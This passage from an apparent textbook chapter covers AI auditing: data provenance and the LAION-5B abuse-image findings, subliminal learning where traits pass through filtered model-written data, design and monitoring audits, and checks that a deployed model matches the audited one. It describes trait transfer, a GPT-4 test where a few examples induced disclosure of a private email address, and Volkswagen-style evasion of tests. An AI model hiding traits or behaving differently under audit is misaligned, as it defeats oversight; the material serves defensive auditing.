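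The team then selected the images most likely to be illegal, using keywords and the explicit-content scores from LAION's own software. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches, so the researchers never had to view or download the pictures. The team then searched for images similar to each confirmed match. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 first matches led to 2,773 candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those were matches, or about one in 22. The team also used a classifier designed to recognise abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and a list of exact hashes from a US child-protection organisation.

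The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined more than 32 million records. A random sample of that size would have contained about six of the 1,008 validated instances. The team's search probably still missed many instances. About 30 per cent of the links it checked were already dead, and Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times the number found.

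LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and with Stanford's own list, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed tens of millions of other links, partly so that nobody could compare the two versions and obtain a list of illegal images. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes larger estimates. This seems too strong, because the lists contain only images that somebody had already identified, and an exact hash no longer matches once anyone has altered the image. LAION's point that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead is more convincing.

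Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised the new version but also wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn. Runway ML removed an older version of Stable Diffusion that same week. Thiel could audit the data only because LAION had published it, and most developers of large commercial models do not publish theirs.

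### Traits that reading the data does not reveal

A bad record may not look bad to a person or a program, so every search described so far can miss it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with experiments on what they called subliminal learning, summarised in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). The researchers instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave in broadly harmful ways also passed on that behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

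Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary English. Their teachers, each told to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points, and for eagles by 11. The effect was small for two other animals and not significant for owls. The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points, although anyone reading the training data would have expected it to fall.

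It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one set-up, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13 per cent with no prompt. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile. But the original experiments had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues worked with small open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

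Fragility also has a drawback for an auditor, who could test a student under the wrong prompt and see nothing. The auditor could test for the wrong trait, too. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait in the model's weights. They cite Cloud and colleagues' proof that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. A trait should therefore change the weights in much the same way whatever the data is about, whereas skills vary from task to task. Egan and colleagues had one teacher produce several datasets, trained the same base model on each, and isolated the weight change that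 was most consistent across the resulting models. When they exaggerated that change, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. The method recovered the trait without anyone naming it beforehand. But it always returns a change, even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result.

An auditor therefore can't clear data that another model wrote just by reading it. This makes the first step of the audit, establishing origin, more important. The auditor needs to find out which model produced the data, what instructions it had, and whether it shares a base with the model in training. Gisler and colleagues think that tracking origins and testing the source model directly may still be effective. The benefits office would face this problem if it used a language model to invent the missing self-employed claims and then trained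 a copy of that model on them. The risk is probably smaller if it trains an unrelated model, though the evidence on transfer between different models is mixed.

### From the data to the trained model

After a data audit, the auditor can say where the records came from, which groups they barely cover, and which defects the checks found. Cen and colleagues think an auditor can also tell fairly easily whether a company cleans and balances its data, which is some evidence of how careful it is. But they argue that training data alone can't show whether a hiring system discriminates, because developers can build both discriminatory and fair systems from the same dataset. Given the benefits files, for example, one team might delete incomplete records, which could remove most of the self-employed claimants, whose paperwork is seldom complete. Another team might keep those records and estimate the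 missing figures.

The same limit applies even to a defect as serious as the one in LAION-5B. The Stanford report, as 404 Media quotes it, concluded that the abuse images probably had some influence on the models' output. It could not determine how much, because a model can also produce such images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures of children and of adult sexual activity. Even if the dataset had contained no abuse images, auditors would still have needed to test the trained model to find out what it produces.

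## Auditing design and development

After examining the data, an auditor conducts a design audit to reconstruct the developers' choices, from what they trained the model to predict to who approved its release. Emails, old versions of the code and meeting minutes are usually better evidence than a design document, which may have been written long after the decisions.

### Reconstructing the choices

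The target is the quantity that a model learns to predict. The benefits office wants to know who qualifies, but its developers trained the model to predict what a caseworker decided. They could have used the results of appeals instead, but that would have counted everyone who was wrongly refused and never appealed as correctly refused. The auditor writes the ideal target beside the actual one and looks for people whose results differ between the two. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which covers models used in hospitals, includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

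The auditor next examines the features, the pieces of information that the model uses. The same checklist describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all statistically significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor. In the benefits office, a count of past telephone calls might have a similar effect. The auditor can ask the developers to retrain the model without that count and then see whose claims get a different result.

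Many models produce a score, so developers also have to set the threshold for refusing a claim. Suppose that at one setting the benefits model wrongly refuses 500 claims a year and wrongly approves 300. At a more lenient setting, it wrongly refuses 250 and wrongly approves 700. The first setting produces fewer errors overall, but the second leaves fewer families without money they are owed. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, argue that nobody can make such a choice without stating the values behind it. An auditor should therefore find out who chose the threshold and what reason they gave, and should report it as a finding if the developer simply kept the software's default.

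For tests run before release, the auditor needs a list of everything the developers ran, including tests they left out of their report, and the date they decided what would count as a pass. The auditor then repeats some of the tests. How the developers summarised the results also matters, because an average can hide large differences between tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers gave the model somebody's email address and then tried to make the model reveal it. The model never did so when they simply asked. After they showed it one example of such a disclosure, it revealed the address 51 per cent of the time, and after three examples, 84 per cent. The average of 45 per cent would hide both the model's resistance to a simple request and how few examples it took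 to overcome that resistance.

Eticas, the audit firm where Galdon Clavell and her colleagues work, converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grades the system on its worst result. This system got an E, the lowest grade. Setting the thresholds also involves judgement. Eticas gives the highest severity to a disclosure rate of 60 per cent, but to a rate of only 30 per cent when a model reproduces personal data from its training, because the user then has no idea that anyone's data is exposed. Eticas has published the thresholds for this example but keeps most of the others private, so outsiders would struggle to check its other grades.

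Finally, the auditor establishes who could have stopped the release. An organisation chart may name a manager with that power, but the auditor should also ask whether the manager saw the test results and has ever delayed a release. Suppose the head of the benefits office had promised a minister that the model would start in April, and the developers discovered in March that it mishandled claims from self-employed people. If they could report the problem only to the head of the office, there was no effective control over the release.

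### When cost stands in for need

Extensive, competent testing can fail to reveal a poor choice of target, as happened with a widely used American health algorithm. US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's system automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

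Researchers outside a company can usually show that a system treats groups differently but have to guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, the data that went into them, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. They compared Black and white patients with the same score. If R is the score and Y is a measure of health, the score is unbiased in their sense when

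E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than white patients, who had 3.8.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. In the hospital's sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses on average than white patients but cost only 12 per cent more. They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked many Black patients too low. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is easy to measure reliably.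 An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would also have passed it.

Two figures measure different effects of a correction. In a simulation described by NIHCM, a US health research foundation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised Black patients' share of the group selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to HealthExec. Bias here means the extra chronic conditions of Black patients compared with white patients who have the same score. Neither figure measures whether patients' health improved.

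The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. It found 48,772 more chronic conditions among the Black patients.

The researchers found the disparity by examining outputs in bulk, and they could explain it because they knew how the developers had designed the algorithm. A design auditor could have raised the problem before the first patient received a score by asking whether cost means the same thing for everyone. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped manufacturers would carry out basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) later set out four steps for organisations that want to check their own systems. TechTarget summarises the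 first as listing every algorithm in use and putting somebody in charge of monitoring them. In the second, the organisation fills in a table with each algorithm's ideal target, actual target and risk of bias.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, devised a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before a product launches. The auditors use the company's published AI principles as their criterion. The paper illustrates the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

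The auditors begin with scoping. They read the product request, confirm which principles apply and look at similar systems elsewhere, but barely examine the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and people from groups the system might harm.

During mapping, auditors record who worked on the system and interview them about how they made decisions. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. A family may lose its children if the screening tool raises a false alarm, or a child may die if it misses a case. The photo booth is less worrying, but it may exclude customers who don't smile in the expected way, including some autistic people.

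In the third stage, the auditors collect documents and check that they have everything the developers should have produced, such as datasheets and model cards, which describe how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors may make the developers write it, or may write it themselves. This is practical, but a document written for the audit is weaker evidence than one written during development, and auditors who write documents themselves end up reviewing their own work.

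The auditors then run their own tests, focusing on the failures they identified earlier. For the screening tool, they might invent families that differ in race or income and compare the scores. They chart each risk by its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, which Raji and colleagues call reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They put the documents into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone could later reconstruct the main decisions. The consultancy might approve the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and turning the automatic camera off by default, but it might well cancel the screening tool.

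The auditors advise on that decision, but the company's leaders make it. Raji and colleagues do not specify how large a difference between groups the auditors should accept. They also admit that employees who audit their employer share its interests. In the benefits office, a principle such as "we treat claimants fairly" would give an internal auditor a starting point, but the auditor and the head of the office could still disagree about whether 250 wrongful refusals were fair.

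### Roles, interviews and a maturity matrix

Kim and colleagues wrote their framework for outside assessors and give more detailed rules for reaching a conclusion. The assessors first find the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix has a row for each role and a column for each stage of the work, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it. The cells are for recording how much responsibility each group had at each stage. Kim and colleagues leave them blank because the answers vary between organisations, and use the matrix to decide whom to question closely about what.

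Assessors tailor some of the interview questions to each role. They ask leaders which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. They ask developers how they chose their metrics and why they didn't use a model that was easier to interpret. They ask end-users how they turn the model's output into a decision. They also ask everyone who should own the key decisions at each stage. If developers and managers each name the other group, probably nobody owns those decisions. Assessors also collect the data, models, documents and source code, including the code used to analyse the experiments.

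Assessors enter what they learn in a maturity matrix. The report template lists 41 topics in five stages, and assessors rate both the process and its outcomes for each topic as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. One topic is whether the team considered alternatives. The process is Lagging if the team never compared the system with the existing method or anything simpler, and Basic if it looked only at the existing method. It is Intermediate if the team also considered some simple alternatives without AI in limited depth, and Industry-Leading if it explored enough of them thoroughly. The outcome rating depends on whether there is good reason to believe the AI system is better. The benefits office might get a low rating on this topic if it never tried a short program that applies the income limit directly.

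In this framework, "outcomes" include anything a stage produces, such as a dataset or a plan for handling risks. Much of the outcomes column is therefore still process audit.

The rules for rating a stage are strict:

| What the assessors find | Rating for the stage |
|---|---|
| They lack the access to rate at least one topic | 1 |
| At least one topic is Lagging | 2 |
| The lowest topic is Basic | 3 |
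| Every topic is Intermediate or better | 4 |

The lowest stage rating becomes the rating for the whole system, so an excellent testing programme can't compensate for a careless choice of target. The drawback is that a single Lagging among 82 ratings limits the system to a 2, whether the fault is missing paperwork or a model that harms people. Readers need the ratings for each topic to tell these cases apart. The report template includes them, along with recommendations based on what the next level up requires. The matrix is long and needs proofreading. One row gives a team the highest outcome rating if "all of the input" from the people concerned "has not been incorporated", which is presumably a misprint.

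### Two trials of the framework

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a private company with more than 1,000 employees. After the company had withdrawn the tool, they interviewed four people who had worked on it. The second was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency of similar size allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including three who would use the tool.

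The company built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team didn't properly consult the people whose daily work the tool was supposed to support. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The intended users received it badly during testing, and the company never put it into use.

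At the housing agency, one prospective user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people but could not get it. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some of the knowledge behind the early decisions had been lost. The same user found it hard to answer questions about work done long ago, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions at all.

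These findings are useful, since an auditor who looked only at the tagging tool's accuracy would have missed the main reason it failed. But they are weak evidence for the framework as a whole. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance records or documentation for either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the examination of outcomes. Their own rules would require an assessor with so little access to give the lowest rating. They also used the first interviews to help design the matrix, then applied it to the same system. Nobody from an affected community took part. Kim and colleagues describe the trials as exploratory and say a proper test would follow organisations over time and compare them with others that did not use the framework.

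They also interviewed six experts in auditing or governance, who mostly thought the framework was sound and easy to learn. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. If money is short, Kim and colleagues suggest doing the assessment at the very beginning, when people still remember their reasons and can cheaply abandon a bad idea.

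### What a management-system certificate covers

Many companies prefer to have their management system certified, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which they run their work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for management systems that cover AI. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the standard requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks through systematic impact assessments, but gives limited guidance on how to turn a word like "fairness" into something an auditor can measure.

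If a vendor with this certificate offers the benefits office a model, the office can reasonably conclude that a certifier found processes for managing AI risks at the company, but not that the model gets 98 per cent of claims right or treats self-employed people properly. This is because a certifier can approve the process for choosing a target without agreeing that the chosen target was a good one. The office should also check which parts of the vendor's business the certificate covers. A certified vendor can still face a lawsuit over its system's decisions, and the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk AI is a separate procedure.

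Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that ISO/IEC 42001 certification establishes whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products, and both report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. A developer who approves code without understanding it may follow every step of a certified process and still be unable to explain the design to an auditor.

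Their proposed remedy resembles an oral examination. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and questions the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design and the behaviour of the code, and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally knows. If they fail, they must pause that work and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. Auditors would therefore have the power to stop a release, which Raji and colleagues don't give them. As evidence that the problem is growing, Bodkin and colleagues report that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. That is a reason to try such audits, though it doesn't show that they would work.

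### Experience in other industries

When companies began to automate their bookkeeping in the 1950s, financial auditors tried to avoid examining the computer systems and kept to manual checks, working "around the computer", as Raji and colleagues recount. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding scandal and a new US law on corrupt practices pushed companies to build controls throughout their accounting systems, which gave auditors more reason to examine those systems directly.

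Medical devices and aircraft have a longer tradition of auditable design than AI systems. US law requires medical device makers to follow design controls, a documented method of checking that the finished product suits its intended use and that the maker has anticipated the risks. Raji and colleagues credit such practices with dramatic improvements in safety, and note that commercial airlines have about one accident per two million flights. They also attribute that record to many years of joint work by manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators, so we can't tell from it how much the audits contributed. The same tradition did not prevent the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

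A certifier can also approve a company's procedures while the company cheats. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, certified the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which was filling breast implants with undeclared industrial silicone. Women with the implants sued the certifier. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or look through the manufacturer's business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. An auditor who compared PIP's silicone purchases with its production would have had a better chance of noticing the undeclared silicone. The equivalent for an AI system is to retrieve the model in use and check that it is the one the developers tested.

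In a pilot known as Pre-Cert, the US Food and Drug Administration explored whether it could assess a software company's practices and then review the company's individual medical products less closely. It ended the pilot after concluding that such a system would need new legislation, so the pilot didn't settle whether good developers reliably make safe products.

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not easily settle the question either. Careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would probably have had fewer accidents even without one. A researcher would need each company's accident record from before it applied, and a similar group of companies that never applied.

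## Auditing monitoring and changes after release

A design audit examines a system as it stood at release, but the benefits office may run its model for years. In that time, claimants' circumstances change, developers update the software and busy staff skip checks. An auditor who returns later needs to find out whether the office would notice if the model's decisions got worse, and whether the system in use is still the one that was audited.

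### Controls that worked over a period

Operating effectiveness is familiar from SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as data security. *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* (DeKock, 2024) explains that a Type 1 report covers the controls in place on one day, such as 1 June, and a Type 2 report covers a span of time, such as 1 June to 31 December. Both apply the same standard, but the auditor gathers less evidence for a Type 1 report.

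According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, a Type 1 auditor looks at how the company designed and implemented its controls, and a Type 2 auditor also tests random samples from the whole period. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor picks some employees who have left and confirms that the company revoked their access and recorded this in its ticketing system.

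The benefits office requires a caseworker to telephone the claimant before any payment stops. For a Type 1 conclusion, an auditor could read the rule and watch a caseworker follow it. For a Type 2 conclusion, the auditor would list every payment that stopped between January and June, draw 60 at random, and check each for a record of a call made beforehand. The list should come from the payment system, because a call log would omit payments that stopped without a call.

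If all 60 have a record, the rare-failure formula lets the auditor rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. The auditor can't rule out a rate of 2 per cent, because a control that fails that often would still produce 60 clean cases about 30 per cent of the time. If four records are missing, and all four are for payments stopped during a fortnight in April when agency staff were covering, the auditor has found a weakness that a visit in June would not have revealed.

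### Testing the monitoring

Monitoring is also a control, so the same distinction applies. The auditor begins with the plan. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would require agencies to specify how they will detect drift, what thresholds trigger a review, and how they will retrain or adjust the system. It gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may perform poorly on claims involving long COVID.

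The auditor next checks whether the monitoring logs are complete. If the payment system shows 40,000 decisions last year and the log contains 38,500, the auditor finds out why the other 1,500 are missing. They might be paper claims that staff typed in by hand, which could easily have a higher error rate than the rest.

The auditor then follows past alarms to see who received each one, how soon they looked at it, what they found, and whether the problem went away. Suppose the dashboard sent nine alerts in a year, and staff investigated three and closed the other six without a note. The software worked, but the control as a whole mostly failed. The auditor can also work backwards from a known failure, such as a run of successful appeals by self-employed claimants, to see whether any alarm came first. The auditor should also check the history of the settings, because somebody who raised the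 alert threshold from five percentage points to eight may have had a good reason or may just have wanted fewer emails.

Past alarms reveal little about errors that nobody noticed. An auditor can estimate how many there were by planting faulty cases. If the auditor adds 50 wrongly decided claims to the pile that reviewers check, and they catch 40, the catch rate is 80 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 90 per cent. If the same reviewers found 60 real errors that quarter, the decisions they checked probably contained about 75.

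That estimate assumes the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. An auditor who invents errors may make them too obvious, so it is better to copy mistakes the office found in some other way. The auditor must also keep the planted claims out of the payment system and the office's statistics.

### How long an alarm takes

Each week, a team at the office re-decides 200 claims. The model's error rate has been 4 per cent, and the team raises an alarm when the week's rate is more than three standard deviations above that. The standard deviation of a weekly rate is

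√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.0139

or 1.39 percentage points. The alarm threshold is therefore 4 + (3 × 1.39) ≈ 8.2 per cent, which in practice means 17 errors or more.

If the true rate rises to 6 per cent, the team finds 12 errors in an average week, well below the 17 needed for an alarm. The standard deviation is then about 1.68 percentage points, so the threshold is (8.16 − 6) / 1.68 ≈ 1.28 standard deviations above the new average. Under a normal approximation, the weekly rate exceeds the threshold about 10 per cent of the time. If each week has an independent chance q of producing an alarm, the average wait is 1/q weeks, which is about ten weeks here. An exact binomial calculation gives a chance of 9.5 per cent and a wait of ten and a half weeks.

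The office makes about 770 decisions a week, so by then the model would have made roughly 160 more mistakes than at the old rate. The chance that no alarm would have sounded within 20 weeks is more than one in ten.

| Decisions checked each week | Errors that trigger an alarm | Weekly chance of an alarm at a 6% error rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 9.5% | 10.6 weeks |
| 400 | 28 | 23% | 4.4 weeks |
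| 770 (all of them) | 48 | 41% | 2.4 weeks |

Doubling the sample doubles the work but cuts the wait by more than half, because weekly rates vary less by chance and the threshold moves closer to 6 per cent.

Lowering the threshold is cheaper. At two standard deviations, 14 errors trigger an alarm and the average wait falls to about three weeks. But the team would get a false alarm about every 32 weeks, instead of once in six years at three standard deviations, and staff who see too many false alarms may stop investigating alarms.

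The team could also keep a running total, known as a CUSUM chart. Each week they would add the number of errors minus, say, ten, reset the total to zero if it went negative, and raise an alarm if it passed a set threshold. Several mildly bad weeks could then add up to an alarm. By an approximate calculation, this would shorten the wait to five or six weeks without more false alarms.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80 per cent, they will measure a true error rate of 6 per cent as 4.8 per cent. With the threshold still at 17 errors, the average wait for an alarm grows from ten weeks to more than a year. This is a good reason to test reviewers with planted faulty cases before trusting the alarm.

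They also assume that the team learns the right answer within the week. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that the right answer may arrive late or never, and argues that an audit should be treated as an estimate of the risk that a system is breaking its requirements. An office that relied on appeals to learn the right answer would have to add the months an appeal takes.

### Why audit conclusions expire

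An audit's conclusion can go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about frontier AI systems may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certification to specify the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the model, and to define which changes are material. If a condition stopped holding, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change.

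For the benefits office, an auditor might write that a conclusion applies to version 3.2 of the model, with its current refusal threshold, for claims made online. The conclusion might expire after a year. To allow for drift in the applicant population, it might also expire as soon as self-employed people exceed 15 per cent of applicants.

Repeating a whole audit after every change would be wasteful, so Brundage and colleagues propose auditing faster-changing parts more often. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated checks would run continuously on the parts that change fastest, such as configuration. Information security and aviation already use versions of this arrangement, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system should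 require a new certification.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* offers a partial answer for US agencies in its "material-model-change trigger". It gives four factors for deciding whether an update is material:

- Outcomes: does the update move approval rates, or their distribution across protected groups, by more than a threshold set in advance?
- Reasoning: do different factors now drive the decisions, such as medical evidence instead of work history?
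- Populations: does the update make the system worse for some group, even if overall accuracy improves?
- Architecture: have developers changed the system's basic structure, or only retrained it on new data?

The separate test for populations is important because a threshold for the overall rate can miss a large change in one group. Suppose the benefits office retrains its model, and the refusal rate for self-employed applicants rises from 30 to 40 per cent while everybody else's stays at 30. Self-employed people are a tenth of applicants, so the overall rate rises by only one point, which is below a two-point threshold.

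The reasoning test looks harder to apply. The article suggests running the same cases through a neural network before and after retraining, using interpretability tools to check whether its internal activations have changed. But almost any retraining will change them somewhat, so the agency would have to decide how much change matters. A change in architecture is easier to check but less informative, because a completely new design could give the same decisions.

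After a material change, the agency would update its documentation, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the change effectively alters the rule the agency applies, the agency would have to follow the usual legal procedure for amending a rule.

Small changes can still add up. If six updates each raise the refusal rate by half a point, the rate rises by three points in total, but no single update would cross a two-point threshold. An auditor should compare each new version with the last audited version, not only with the one just before it.

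### Is the audited system the one in use?

Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during official emissions tests than on the road, as was revealed in 2015. An AI developer could do something similar, but the system an auditor examined can also differ from the one in use for innocent reasons, such as routine maintenance. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a claim about a system "bound" if other people can later work out exactly which configuration it refers to. An unbound claim may be true of the system that was tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system they are using.

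The simplest evidence is a version record, which lists who changed what, when, and with whose approval. It shows only what people wrote down, but the auditor can compare it with server timestamps. A version name may also cover several configurations. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it unusually agreeable, then reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

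Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed label they could find, a code that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes for six model names by repeatedly sending the same prompt with fixed settings. Even under a model name with a fixed date, which developers generally treat as a stable version, responses carried at least 37 different codes. No single code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of any model's responses.

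This shows that the name can refer to more than one configuration, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI doesn't fully document what the code means, and a new code could reflect a different server. OpenAI has since deprecated the code.

A file hash provides stronger evidence. If the model file on the office's server has the same hash as the one the auditor examined, the two are almost certainly identical. A match doesn't prove the server is using that file. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the file, so someone could lower the score at which the office refuses claims without changing the model's hash. The auditor should also hash the settings and the surrounding code.

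To connect the file with actual decisions, the auditor can replay logged cases by feeding the stored inputs for, say, 500 past claims into the audited version and comparing the results with what the office decided at the time. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single mismatch shows that something differs. If all 500 match, the audited version could have produced those decisions, but so could a slightly different one. A version that differs on one claim in 1,000 would match on all 500 about 61 per cent of the time. Replay also depends on the office having kept its log honestly.

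Language models are harder to replay because they usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that even the underlying probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because a server processes several users' requests together and may send identical requests to different chips. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers instead of looking for an exact match.

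Hardware attestation avoids this problem. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of a processor and commits to the weights and settings at startup. The hardware then certifies a key that signs each response. By checking the signature, an auditor can establish which configuration produced the response without seeing the weights. Any change in configuration produces a different attestation report. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. It also requires special hardware, considerable engineering and the provider's cooperation.

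A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe the statement as

C(x, w) = y

where C is the computation, x is an input that the auditor can see, w is secret information such as the model's weights, and y is the output. If the provider has already committed to the approved weights, a valid proof establishes that the approved model turned this input into this output. It doesn't establish that approving the model was sensible or that the input was true. The benefits office could prove that it had run the right model on another worker's wages.

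The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Chauvin and colleagues report that one system took several minutes to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scaramuzza and colleagues think full proofs suit audits on demand, where confidentiality matters and speed doesn't. For services that handle many requests, they describe methods that need less computation but give only statistical confidence. One produces proofs for a random sample of requests, and another hides test inputs among the real ones to detect a switch to a different model.

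### Checking models served by other companies

Many organisations use a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on another company's computers. Without that company's help, an outside auditor can examine only the model's responses.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then estimates the distance between them:

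distance = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are answers from the API, and k counts the positions where two answers match. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and the distance is zero apart from chance variation. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected alterations such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent.

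In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each offering one company's version of a Meta Llama model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

The models have since been replaced, but later researchers built on the method. Chauvin and colleagues made checks cheap enough to run every hour. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. Checking one model hourly would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. In trials, the check could often detect a single step of further training.

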